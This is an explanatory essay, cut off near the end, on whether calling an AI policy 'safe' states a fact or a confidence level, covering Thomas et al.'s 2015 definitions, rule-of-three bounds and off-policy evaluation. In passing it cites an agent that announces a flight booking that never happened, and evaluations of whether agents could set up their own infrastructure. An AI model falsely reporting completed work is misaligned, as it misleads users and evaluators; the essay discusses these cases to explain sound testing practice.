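# Is a "safe" AI policy a fact about the policy or a statement of confidence given data?

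## Policies, test data and confidence

A policy is the rule by which an AI system, such as a robot or a language model, chooses its actions. Developers usually test a policy before they use it, and if the test goes well, someone may call the policy safe. "Safe" can describe how the policy actually behaves, or how confident the test results allow people to be about its behavior. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) notes in passing that it uses the word in the second sense, to state a belief about a policy given the data. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the test, because a policy can pass a good test and still be dangerous.

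### Policies, episodes and returns

Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation that develops the same work at length, sets out the usual picture. An agent makes an observation of its environment, which is the part of the world that matters to its task. It selects an action. The action moves the environment into a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the new state is. The loop repeats for a limited number of steps and then stops. One complete run is an episode, the full record of it is a trajectory, and the total reward over the run is the return. (Some versions count later rewards for less.)

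The dissertation's worked example is a grid of sixteen squares. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the episode ends when it reaches the bottom right corner or after 100 steps. Most squares give a reward of −1 on entry, but one gives −10, another gives +1, and the final corner gives +10. An agent that walks down the left side and then along the bottom gets a return of 7, while a six-step route through the −10 square gets at most −2.

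The best policy for this grid has to involve chance. The agent should ideally stay on the square that earns a point and leave just before time runs out, but it cannot see the clock, so it can only leave with some fixed probability at each step. A policy can therefore be a fixed rule and still produce different episodes from run to run, and many environments add further randomness.

Averaging the return over all that chance gives the policy's performance:

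ρ(π) = E[G(H) | H ~ π]

Here π is the policy, H is a trajectory that the policy produces, G(H) is the return of that trajectory, and E is the average over all possible trajectories, weighted by their probability. Thomas rescales returns so that ρ(π) lies between 0 and 1. Testers don't observe ρ(π) directly but can estimate it by running, say, a few hundred episodes and averaging their returns.

The same terms apply to language models. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the policy corresponds to the model's parameters, and its actions are mostly text. The environment may be a set of tools, a web page or a machine that runs code, and its response is the next observation. A policy in the 2015 dissertation uses only the latest observation, whereas a language-model agent's next action depends on the whole history of the episode. *The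 Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts older training, where an episode is one prompt and one response, with agentic training, where the model acts and observes over many steps. The reward may come only at the end. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is a weighted sum of several criteria, and task completion is the main one.

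People who test such agents often use other words. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial and its full record a transcript. It also notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with its harness, the software that passes the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. For a safety test, then, the policy is the model and harness combined. If the developer swaps the harness after the test, the result is strictly speaking a different policy with its own harm rate.

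### The harm rate

For a safety test, a simpler measure than the return is often enough. The harm rate, p, is the fraction of episodes in which the policy would cause a specified harm in a given environment. It is a special case of performance, because if an episode's return is 0 when the harm occurs and 1 when it does not, then ρ(π) = 1 − p.

A policy's test results depend heavily on how failure is specified. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for testing policies that a vendor supplies as a sealed program. The client assigns a penalty to each unsafe action and counts a violation when the total for an episode exceeds an agreed limit. An episode also counts as a failure if the policy does not do its task, since a policy that ended every episode at once would commit no violations but be useless. The results also depend on what the tester inspects. Anthropic gives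 the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a successful booking, when the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A tester who read only the announcements would measure how often the agent claims to have booked a flight, rather than how often it has.

The harm rate belongs to a policy and an environment together. The same agent among different users may well have a different p.

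### A test with 300 episodes

Suppose a shop wants to use a customer-service agent, and the harm is paying a refund that the shop's rules forbid. The shop will accept the agent only if it does this in under 1% of episodes. A tester runs 300 independent episodes without changing the agent's policy. If none of them shows the harm, the tester certifies that the policy is harmful in under 1% of episodes. If any of them does, the tester withholds the certificate. A policy is good if its true harm rate is under 1% and bad if the rate is 1% or more, whether or not anyone has tested it.

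"Independent" means that the outcome of one episode has no bearing on the outcome of another. GS and colleagues ensure this by resetting their simulator before every episode and drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances. For the refund agent, independence would require a newly drawn customer and a clean database for each conversation, with no memory of earlier ones. Three hundred conversations with the same ten customers would not be independent, because a customer who causes one failure is likely to cause another.

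The example contains two percentages that are easy to run together. The 1% is a share of episodes, and it records how much harm the shop will tolerate. The other percentage is the permitted error, δ, which is a share of tests: the largest fraction of the time that the procedure may pass a bad policy in the long run. Here δ is 5%, and the figure of 300 follows from it, since a policy with a harm rate of exactly 1% would get through 300 episodes without harm slightly less than 5% of the time. The confidence level is 1 − δ, or 95%. (Thomas and colleagues call δ itself the confidence level, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.)

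GS and colleagues make the same distinction in their certificates, where the confidence level deals with statistical uncertainty and the threshold with tolerance of risk. They describe a maximum failure rate of 5% as 95% reliability, which is easily confused with 95% confidence. A client could ask for 95% reliability at 90% confidence, or 90% reliability at 95% confidence. Their procedure is also less strict than the refund test, because it allows some failures as long as their calculated upper limit on the failure rate does not exceed the threshold.

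### What is fixed and what is random

Much of the difficulty in reading a certificate comes from losing track of which quantities could have turned out differently. In the refund example, the quantities divide as follows.

| Quantity | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | fixed | the same |
| Its true harm rate, p | fixed, unknown | the same, still unknown |
| The threshold (1%) and δ (5%) | fixed by choice | the same |
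| The records of 300 episodes | random | one observed set |
| The number of harmful episodes | random, from 0 to 300 | one number, such as 0 |
| Whether the tester issues a certificate | random | yes or no |

The true harm rate is unknown, but it is not random in the way the data are, because running the test cannot change it. The data are random because the tester might have drawn other customers and the agent might have made other choices. Anything the tester computes from the data, including the certificate, is random for the same reason.

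An agent with a true harm rate of 0.5%, which makes it a good policy, will get through 300 episodes without harm only about 22% of the time. If two auditors test this policy separately by the same procedure, they will disagree roughly one time in three, with one issuing the certificate and the other refusing it.

Statisticians write a random quantity as a capital letter and its observed value as the matching small letter. So D is the dataset that the test will produce, which could turn out in many ways, and d is the one dataset that the tester observed. Most guarantees about a testing procedure are about D, but the reader of a certificate has only d.

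Thomas found that audiences for this work often confused confidence with probability. Suppose an executive asks a researcher for a 95% lower bound on a new policy's performance, meaning a figure computed from past data by a method whose result is at or below the true performance at least 95% of the time. The researcher runs the method and gets 0.8. According to the dissertation, it would be wrong to report that the policy's performance will be at least 0.8 with probability 0.95. Both are fixed numbers, so the claim that the performance is at least 0.8 is simply true or false. The researcher should instead say that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound. Before the data were collected, the bound could still have taken different values, so there was a probability of at least 0.95 that it would not exceed the true performance. Statisticians agree on which quantities the procedure treats as random,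 but disagree about whether a finished test can support some other kind of probability.

### Confidence and credence

A method's confidence level is the minimum share of repeated uses in which the method will be right. The tester chooses this level before seeing any data, and the data do not change it.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, such as "this agent's harm rate is below 1%", expressed as a probability. It can change as the person learns more.

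These are different things, and a 95% confidence level does not by itself give anyone a credence of 95%.

### Four readings of one certificate

The refund agent gets through all 300 episodes without harm, and the shop's manager receives the certificate. It gives the threshold, the number of episodes, the result and the confidence level. The manager might take any of these from it:

- The harm rate is below 1%. This is a claim about the agent in its environment.
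- The test rarely passes bad policies. This is a claim about the tester's procedure, and it would be just as true if the agent had failed.
- This policy is probably good. Here the manager expresses a credence about one agent after one test.
- The policy may be deployed. That is a decision, or permission for one.

No two of these are equivalent. A manager can be entitled to one but not the next, even if the tester made no mistake.

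A test record with no successes can also support more than one statement about deployment. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Evaluators divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared position before each one, and count its successes. A record with no successes is a "clean sheet". In one example, the agent has failed ten times at each of four milestones. The researchers ask how many attempts the agent could make in deployment while evaluators can still certify, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%.

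The number of attempts that the test record covers depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty failures on record cover up to 169 attempts, by the analytic bound. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, they cover only 10. Both figures also assume that the agent's chance of success at each milestone is never higher in deployment than it was from the prepared positions, which the test does not check.

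## Two meanings of "this policy is safe"

Thomas and colleagues make the remark about belief while defining their terms. They call a policy safe if they can ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that its performance is at or above ρ⁻, a threshold the user chooses. They add that calling a policy safe is "a statement about our belief concerning that policy given the observed data", not a description of the policy itself. They do not argue for this, and next discuss how an algorithm should choose among several safe policies.

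Thomas repeats the remark in the dissertation and adds in parentheses that calling a policy good or bad, by comparison, describes the policy itself. The addition helps because most readers would probably expect "safe" to mean what Thomas means by "good", which is that the policy's true performance meets the threshold.

### Good policies, safe policies and safe algorithms

Talk of belief suits the problem Thomas and colleagues were working on, because they wanted to judge a new policy before anyone had run it. They had only records of episodes that older policies had produced. They multiplied each episode's return by a weight, which was larger when the new policy was more likely than the old one to take the recorded actions. They then used the weighted returns to calculate a lower bound on the new policy's performance.

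They also apply the word "safe" to algorithms, with a different definition.

| Term | What it describes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Good policy | a policy in an environment | ρ(π) ≥ ρ⁻ |
| Safe policy (2015 sense) | a policy in relation to a set of data | the data give a lower bound on ρ(π), at confidence 1 − δ, of at least ρ⁻ |
| Safe algorithm | a procedure for choosing policies | over random draws of the data, the probability that it returns a bad policy is at most δ |

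The algorithm takes in past data and returns a policy or the message "No Solution Found". To count as safe, it may rely only on the assumption that the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which the rules that produce states, observations and rewards stay the same over time. If it also needs a false but reasonable assumption, such as that an average of weighted returns follows a bell curve, Thomas and colleagues call it semi-safe. The guarantee applies to the algorithm rather than to each policy it returns, so every policy a safe algorithm returns could be bad, as long as it rarely returns one.

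One of Thomas's experiments shows how "good" and "safe" can differ for a single policy. Thomas used 100,000 trajectories from an existing digital marketing policy to assess a new one, and measured performance by click rate. The old policy's observed click rate was 0.432%. The 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.447%, so a user who wanted only to do no worse than before could call the new policy safe. Thomas puts its true rate at about 0.496%, so it was also good. If the user had required at least 0.48%, the new policy would still have been good but not safe, because the lower bound was only 0.447%.

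### The argument, and four cases

Neither work spells out why "safe" should fail to describe the policy itself, but the definitions supply an argument:

1. In a given environment, a policy's performance is a fixed number, whatever data anyone has.
2. Whether a policy is safe in the 2015 sense depends on a bound that someone can calculate from data.
3. The data can differ while the policy and the environment stay the same.
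4. If a description can start or stop applying to a policy while the policy and its environment stay the same, then it does not describe the policy itself.

So "safe", in the 2015 sense, does not describe the policy itself, though the argument does not apply to "good". We can test this with the refund agent. The shop is limiting a harm rate, so the tester needs an upper bound on that rate below 1% instead of a lower bound on performance.

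Suppose two assessors each test the agent on 300 separate episodes. One sees no harm and calculates, with 95% confidence, an upper bound on the harm rate of just under 1%. The other sees two wrongful refunds, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 2.1%. The agent is safe on only the first assessor's data, although it has a single harm rate and neither assessor has made a mistake. If they pool their records, two harmful episodes in 600 give an upper bound slightly above 1%, so they cannot certify the agent. Assessors who share the same data can also disagree if one requires more confidence. At 99% confidence, even 300 episodes without harm give an upper bound of 1.5%.

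Or suppose the shop certifies the agent after 300 clean episodes and keeps testing. The next 700 episodes include six wrongful refunds. The upper bound over all 1,000 episodes is about 1.2%, so the tester withdraws the certificate. The agent is no longer safe in the 2015 sense, although nothing about it has changed. Nor does the withdrawal show that the agent is bad, since the observed rate is 0.6% and the true rate may well be under 1%. "Not safe" in the 2015 sense means only that the evidence falls short, even though the phrase suggests danger in everyday English.

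A bad policy can also pass by luck. An agent with a harm rate of 1.5% will get through 300 episodes without harm in about one test out of 93. It is then safe in the 2015 sense, and the tester has made no error in certifying it. But over its next 10,000 conversations it will pay about 150 wrongful refunds, when the shop was prepared to accept fewer than 100.

A good policy may also be untested. An untested agent that causes harm in 0.2% of episodes is good but not safe, because there are no data from which to calculate an upper bound on its harm rate. A short test would not make it safe, because the upper bound would still be about 3% after 100 episodes without harm.

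These cases support the argument, but they do not fully justify the word "belief". They show that being safe in the 2015 sense is relative to a set of data, a confidence level and a method of calculation. Once those are fixed, anyone can check by arithmetic whether the bound clears the threshold, and the result does not depend on what the shop's manager believes about the agent. Treating the result as a statement about belief requires a further premise, that a person who has such a bound ought to be confident to a matching degree, and statisticians dispute that premise. "A statement about the evidence for that policy" would have been more defensible.

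### The same policy in a new environment

Thomas's comparison also needs a qualification, because the same policy can be good at one shop and bad at another. Suppose the refund agent causes harm in 0.5% of episodes at the shop that tested it. A second shop installs the same agent, with the same model and harness, but many of its customers are practised at talking staff into refunds, and the agent pays out wrongly in 3% of episodes.

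Whether a policy is good therefore depends on its environment, just as whether a key opens the front door depends on the lock. Thomas can leave the environment out of the symbol ρ(π) because the dissertation holds it fixed throughout. Thomas and colleagues use past data to predict the future, so they must assume that the starting conditions and the rules of the environment do not change. They warn that their guarantees are only approximate where the real application departs from the model. They mention that companies that use policies to choose advertisements often retrain them every day because the environment keeps changing.

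Even with this qualification, "good" and "safe" differ because they depend on different things. When the tester withdrew the certificate, the data had changed but the harm rate was the same. Installing the agent in the second shop changed the harm rate, though no one had collected new data.

### What people ordinarily mean by "safe"

The main objection to the 2015 definition is that it misuses the word "safe". In ordinary speech, a person who calls something safe is making a claim about the thing itself, and withdraws the claim if it turns out to be false. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006), a paper on safety in engineering, discusses the *Titanic*, whose hull had sixteen compartments, four of which could fill with water without danger. The ship was therefore believed to be unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. The paper describes the ship as having been far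 from unsinkable despite that belief, not as having been unsinkable until it met the iceberg. Similarly, the manager of a shop whose agent had passed a test by luck would say, "We thought it was safe, and we were wrong." By the 2015 definition, the manager should say instead that the agent was safe when the shop installed it and is not safe now, which sounds like an excuse.

One accident does not always require the manager to retract the claim that the policy is safe. The shop accepted a harm rate of up to 1%, so a single wrongful refund in 5,000 conversations does not show that anyone was wrong. In *What is safety?*, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025) describe two concepts of safety in the literature. Absolute safety is the absence of risk, and relative safety is an acceptable level of risk. A "good" policy is safe in the relative sense. The manager has to retract the claim if they learn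 that the true rate is 1% or more, and accidents are evidence of that only if there are enough of them.

Raheemy and colleagues also asked 518 people, more than half of them safety professionals, "What is safety?" and found no agreed definition. About 24% of the answers treated safety as the prevention of injuries and accidents, 21% as the condition of being or feeling protected, and 2% as the absence of harm. None of the themes they identified defines safety by the strength of the evidence, though "feeling protected" does refer to a state of mind. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from North American construction, utilities and oil and gas, so the survey is weak evidence about how people elsewhere use the word. Aviation's official definition also refers to the world. Training slides from Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, quote the International Civil Aviation Organization's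 manual, which defines safety as the state in which aviation risks "are reduced and controlled to an acceptable level".

Not every definition supports the objector. Raheemy and colleagues quote William Lowrance, who wrote in 1976 that a thing is safe "if its risks are judged to be acceptable". This makes safety depend on somebody's judgment about how much risk to accept, which in the refund example is the choice of 1%, but not on a judgment about whether 300 episodes are enough.

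The 2015 definition of a safe policy also differs from everyday speech in being all-or-nothing. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that people often use "safe" in the comparative, which counts against treating it as all-or-nothing. Under the definition, the refund agent is safe if the upper bound is 0.99% but not if it is 1.01%, though the difference in evidence is trivial. "Good" has the same defect because it also depends on a cutoff.

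### Keeping the word or replacing it

A defender of the 2015 definition can answer that researchers may define a technical term as they like if they say so, as Thomas and colleagues did. Statisticians have long done the same with "significant", which they apply to results that may be unimportant.

But a stipulation works only if people keep to it, and Thomas and colleagues do not. A page after defining a safe policy, they write that their methods "can incorrectly label a policy as safe with probability at most δ". Under their definition, a policy is safe whenever a properly calculated bound clears the threshold, so the label could not be incorrect. The sentence makes sense only if "safe" means "good". Thomas's dissertation uses the word the same way when it describes an error as declaring a policy "to be safe when it is not". The null hypothesis in that passage, the claim the test is meant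 to reject, is that ρ(π) < ρ⁻, so "not safe" there can only mean bad.

Later work also uses "safe" in both senses. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, a survey of their work on systems that recommend things such as advertisements and tutorials, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) repeat the remark about belief almost word for word. They leave out Thomas's comparison with good and bad policies, so they tell readers what "safe" does not mean without giving them a word for the property of the policy itself. They also call a method of calculating bounds "safe" if it makes no false assumptions. Yet at the start of the paper, they explain safe deployment as never deploying a policy that will do worse than the previous one. That is a requirement on the policy's actual performance, and no finite set of data can guarantee that a policy meets it.

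Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, use "safe" in its ordinary sense, to describe solutions that do not result in undesirable behavior. They tested an algorithm that adjusts insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and report that it was safe in all 200 trials because it never changed the treatment in a way that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. Here "safe" describes what happened, which they knew because they could check what each new treatment policy did in the simulator.

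*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) uses wording that avoids the problem. It defines a safe policy by a limit on the probability of a destructive decision, and describes a way to make any policy safe by restricting it to actions that score well enough in a model of the world. As the model becomes less accurate, fewer actions are "verifiably safe", until the policy takes no action at all. The word "verifiably" separates the two meanings, because an action may be harmless even though no one can verify it.

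The other reply to the objection is to use "certified" instead of "safe" for the evidential claim. A person certifies a policy on some evidence at some date. A tester can therefore withdraw a certificate without implying that the policy has changed, and it is not contradictory to call a policy "certified but bad". The word also fixes the troublesome sentences, since Thomas and colleagues meant that their methods certify a bad policy with probability at most δ.

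"Certified" has drawbacks too. It can sound like official approval, and it requires that someone has issued a certificate, whereas a policy can be safe in the 2015 sense if the data support the bound, even if nobody has done the calculation. These drawbacks seem small compared with that of "safe", which can lead a shop manager to mistake a report on a test for a promise about the agent. "Good" and "certified" can together express almost everything that "safe" does.

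### Whether safety includes what people know

Some philosophers of risk would resist handing the word "safe" over entirely to the facts. The traditional definition makes safety the inverse of risk, so that the lower the risk, the higher the safety. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, argues that this leaves out gaps in knowledge. In practice everyone who evaluates a risk is estimating it and may be wrong, and Möller holds that an account of safety has to allow for that. *Safety and decision-making* (2006), a dissertation from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, likewise includes in the concept of safety how uncertain people are of what they know. Möller, Hansson and Peterson put the position into the title of a 2006 paper, *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk*. (Raheemy and colleagues, in their table of definitions, credit that paper with the view that safety is simply a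 state of low risk, which is the view that its title rejects.)

For example, one refund agent might have caused harm in 2 of 400 episodes and another in 200 of 40,000. Both have an estimated harm rate of 0.5%, so an analyst who looked only at the estimates would call them equally safe. But the 95% upper confidence bound is about 1.6% for the first agent and 0.56% for the second. Most people would rather install the agent with the longer record, and on Möller's account they could give the natural reason, which is that it is safer.

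Möller concludes that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable, and proposes an "epistemic, intersubjective" one as the nearest substitute. Like the 2015 definition, this concept makes safety depend on knowledge. But an intersubjective standard would presumably require the two assessors in the earlier example to share their records and agree on a verdict, rather than each keep one based on their own 300 episodes.

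An objective concept of safety may be possible even though we can't be certain whether a policy is good. Nobody can observe an agent's harm rate directly, but people have words for many quantities they can only estimate, such as the distance to a star. Thomas and colleagues describe a policy's true performance as "unknown and often unknowable" and still define their guarantee in terms of it.

Terje Aven, a risk researcher, gave a different reply in 2014. According to Raheemy and colleagues, he agreed that safety is not the opposite of risk if risk means only probabilities, but held that it is if risk also includes uncertainty. The disagreement is then about what "risk" means. Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Safety and Risk*, lists four uses of "risk" and notes that speakers can mean each one objectively, that something bad can happen, or subjectively, that someone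 thinks it can. A tester who wrote "low-risk" instead of "safe" on a certificate would therefore not avoid the ambiguity.

Hansson draws on engineering practice to reach a position close to Möller's. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis puts the probability of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong. He concludes that designing for safety means dealing with uncertainty as well as known probabilities.

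That is a good reason to guard against ignorance, but a weaker reason to define "safe" as a state of knowledge. Lifeboats are part of the ship, and they will save people if the calculations turn out to be wrong. Another thousand test episodes, by contrast, would not change the refund agent. The shop could learn more about the agent's harm rate from them, but the shop and its customers would be better off only if someone acted on the result, for instance by rejecting the agent or letting it approve only small refunds.

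## What the 95% in a frequentist guarantee refers to

The refund agent's certificate gives a confidence level of 95%. The guarantee is frequentist, so its probabilities are long-run frequencies over repeated tests. Deriving the bound shows which parts of a test would vary between repetitions, and therefore what the 95% is a percentage of.

### The bound after a clean test

If the agent's harm rate is p, it gets through one episode without harm with probability 1 − p, and through n independent episodes with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester does not know p, but can try out different values. If p were 2%, only about 0.2% of 300-episode tests would be free of harm. If p were 1%, the figure would be 4.9%. At 0.9% it would be 6.6%. The tester rules out every harm rate under which a clean record would have a probability below the permitted error, δ. The upper bound is the rate at the border:

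(1 − p)^n = δ, and therefore p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For n = 300 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.994%, just under the shop's limit. The tester needed at least 299 episodes to meet that limit.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial produces no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*, use the formula to plan such trials. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that can destroy hearing, and they cite a rate of up to 31% at the dose they consider. Suppose researchers add a treatment that they hope will protect patients. If seven patients receive it and none loses hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate is below 28%, which is lower than the cited 31%. But more than a quarter of all patients could still lose their hearing. Carter and Woolson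 warn against concluding from such a result that a treatment is harmless.

At 95% confidence, the bound is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for n above 30, as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The rule gives 1% for 300 clean episodes and 10% for 30, where the exact bound is 9.5%. A 99% confidence level requires about 4.6 in place of 3.

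The bound is an upper limit on the harm rate, not an estimate of it. In drug safety, regulatory guidance favors using the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects found only after a drug is on the market. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in the field, notes that using the bound as an estimate in this way can make a side effect look more common than it is. If 300 people took part in the trials, the rule gives 1 in 100, even for a side effect that affects 1 in 100,000 patients.

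One wrongful refund changes the result considerably. The tester now needs the harm rate at which a test would show no more than one harmful episode 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 + 300p(1 − p)^299 = 0.05

The solution is about 1.6%, so the agent fails. A test planned from the start to allow one harmful episode would have needed 473 episodes.

### What the 5% counts

The tester's method converts any number of harmful episodes into an upper bound on the agent's harm rate. Zero harmful episodes give a bound of 0.99%, one gives 1.57%, two give about 2.1%, and so on. For a given harm rate, some of these bounds are too low, and the method's error rate is the probability that the test produces one of them.

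| True harm rate | Results that give too low a bound | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | none | 0% |
| 1.0% | no harmful episodes | 4.9% |
| 1.5% | no harmful episodes | 1.1% |
| 1.6% | none or one | 4.7% |

The error rate depends on the unknown true harm rate but never exceeds 5%, so the tester can state a confidence level without knowing anything about the agent. The 95% is the minimum for the method's coverage, the probability that its bound is correct, and for some agents the bound is always correct. The tester could work out the whole table before the first episode, because none of it depends on the test's results.

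### Bounds for a policy nobody has run

A tester can use the binomial formula only after running the policy. Thomas and colleagues bound a new policy's performance using an old policy's records, a method they call high-confidence off-policy evaluation. They begin by reweighting the records, a technique known as importance sampling.

Suppose each episode is one disputed refund. The agent either decides the case alone or asks a colleague, and the return is 1 if the outcome is correct and 0 if not. The agent decides alone 80% of the time under the old policy and would do so 40% of the time under the new one. The shop has 100 records from the old policy.

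| Action | Old policy | New policy | Weight | Episodes | Correct | Correct × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Ask a colleague | 20% | 60% | 3 | 20 | 18 | 54 |

The weight is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. The weighted returns add up to 74, so the estimate for the new policy is 0.74, compared with the old policy's average of 0.58. No one has run the new policy, but the records show how each action tends to turn out, and the tester knows how often the new policy would choose each one.

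When an episode has several steps, the tester multiplies the ratios:

weight = π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁) × π_new(a₂|s₂)/π_old(a₂|s₂) × …

Here s is what the agent observes at each step and a is the action it takes. The environment's probabilities do not appear in the formula because they are the same under both policies and cancel, provided the environment has not changed since the shop made the records.

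The weighted average is unbiased, meaning it equals the new policy's true performance on average over all the datasets the tester might have drawn. Like the 95%, unbiasedness is a property of the method, and the estimate from one dataset can be far off. Thomas gives an extreme case from the grid of sixteen squares. One route makes up about half of the new policy's episodes and more than half of its expected return, but the old policy would produce it with a probability of about 10^−47. The route never appeared in the data, even after 4 million episodes, so the unbiased estimate stayed far below the true value.

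The new policy may also take some action that the old one never takes. An exercise in *Lecture 14* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning (Brunskill, 2020) involves three slot machines. The old policy plays only the second and third. The new one divides its plays equally between the first, which pays 100 one time in fifty, and the second, which pays 1.1 on average. The new policy's true average is 1.55, but the importance sampling estimate averages only 0.55 because the records contain no plays of the first machine. If rewards cannot be negative, omissions like this only lower the estimate, so it can still support a lower bound on the new policy's performance.

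This error can make the new policy look safer than it is. If a tester weights the harmful episodes and adds them up, the total leaves out any harm from actions that the old policy never took. It is safer to give each harmless episode a return of 1 and calculate a lower bound on the harmless share.

### From an estimate to a bound

To turn weighted returns into a lower bound, the tester subtracts a margin from their average. A concentration inequality is a theorem about how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. A well-known one, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to independent values between 0 and b:

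lower bound = average − b√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

In the example with two actions, the largest possible weighted return is 3, so b = 3. With 100 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.37. The new policy's estimated return is 0.74, so the lower bound is 0.74 − 0.37 = 0.37. This is below the old policy's 0.58, so the shop cannot conclude that the new policy is better.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes little about the data, so its bounds are wide. After 300 clean test episodes, it would put the refund agent's harm rate below 7.1%, compared with 0.994% from the binomial formula, which uses the fact that every episode either causes harm or does not.

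Importance weights make this much worse. If an episode had ten decisions like the one in the example, its weight could be as high as 3^10, or 59,049. Even with 100,000 records, the margin would be about 229, on a scale where performance runs from 0 to 1. Brunskill reports a real calculation for mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. The policy's true performance was 0.19. From 100,000 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound that was millions below zero. That bound is correct, and the method has at least 95% coverage, but the bound adds no information because performance can't be below 0 anyway.

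Thomas and colleagues get around the problem by capping the weighted returns. They replace every value above a cap, c, with c itself. This can only lower the true mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the new policy's performance. The bound is then

lower bound = capped average − 7c·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) − √(2s²·ln(2/δ)/n)

where s² is the sample variance of the capped values. The cap has replaced the largest possible value, and the term that contains it shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. If the cap is too high, the margin is large. If it is too low, little of the return is left to average. The researchers choose it with a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest, because the theorem requires a cap that does not depend on the data in the bound. Thomas notes that an earlier method by Bottou and colleagues took its cutoff from the same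 data, and so gives only an approximate bound.

### Exact and approximate bounds

Thomas calls the capped inequality an exact method. Its error rate is at most δ if the environment fits the model. Thomas and colleagues also use two approximate methods, which usually give higher lower bounds from the same data.

Student's t-test treats the average of the weighted returns as if it followed a bell curve, which is nearly true with enough episodes, by the central limit theorem. In the example with two actions, the t-test gives a lower bound of about 0.56, much higher than Hoeffding's 0.37. If the shop required a performance of at least 0.5, the new policy would pass with the t-test and fail with Hoeffding's inequality, on the same 100 records and at the same stated confidence.

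The other is the bootstrap, in which the recorded sample stands in for all the data that the tester might have collected. A computer draws 2,000 new samples of the same size from the recorded one, with replacement, and averages each. In the simplest version, the lower bound is the value that 5% of these averages fall below. Thomas and colleagues use a version called BCa, which also corrects for bias and skew. The bootstrap depends on the recorded sample resembling that larger set of data, which it cannot do if it lacks the rare episodes with very large weights.

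Their policy improvement algorithm is therefore safe when it uses the capped inequality and semi-safe when it uses the t-test or the bootstrap. In the safe version, the 95% is a minimum long-run share, given the model of the environment. In the semi-safe version, it is a target that the long-run share should come close to but may fall below.

Thomas and colleagues defend the weaker standard by arguing that if the environment changes over time, assuming it is fixed may be a more serious error than using a slightly wrong bell curve. This is reasonable, though it only justifies one approximation by comparison with a larger one. They also say that BCa is reliable enough for medical researchers to use it routinely. Routine use shows that the method is widely accepted, but it is weak evidence of the method's error rate on importance-weighted returns, which can be far more skewed than most medical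 data.

### Counting the errors

Researchers can count a bound's mistakes in a simulation because they know the true mean, whereas a tester with real data never finds out whether a bound was correct. Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100, which they chose because it has a long upper tail, as weighted returns do. They calculated 95% lower bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 values, ran 100,000 trials, and recorded how often the bound was above 100.

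The capped inequality produced no errors. The t-test's error rate was below 5% with small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout.

In the dissertation, Thomas reran the experiment with a million trials and samples as small as five. The results for the inequality and the t-test did not change. The bootstrap's error rate was now above 5%, though it stayed close to that level over most of the range. A small excess is easier to detect with more trials, because chance typically shifts a measured rate of 5% by about 0.07 percentage points with 100,000 trials and by about 0.02 with a million. The bootstrap therefore slightly exceeded the permitted error rate, even in a fairly easy test.

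The inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials, which by the rule of three implies, at 95% confidence, an error rate below about 0.003% for this distribution and sample size. So a bound with a stated confidence of 95% is correct almost every time in this setting. But the bounds are lower than they need to be, so a user who relies on them will turn down good policies that a less conservative method would have passed.

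The experiment is weaker evidence about the approximate methods. A draw from this gamma distribution exceeds ten times the mean only about once in 23 million, whereas the route in Thomas's grid had a weight above 10^46. The bootstrap may well keep its error rate close to 5% on data with moderate weights, but the experiment does not establish that it would on data like the grid's.

### Where the randomness goes

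Thomas's executive wanted a 95% lower bound on a new policy's performance, and the researcher came back with 0.8. The dissertation expresses the guarantee behind that figure like this:

Pr(ρ(π) ≥ Λ(π|D, δ)) ≥ 1 − δ

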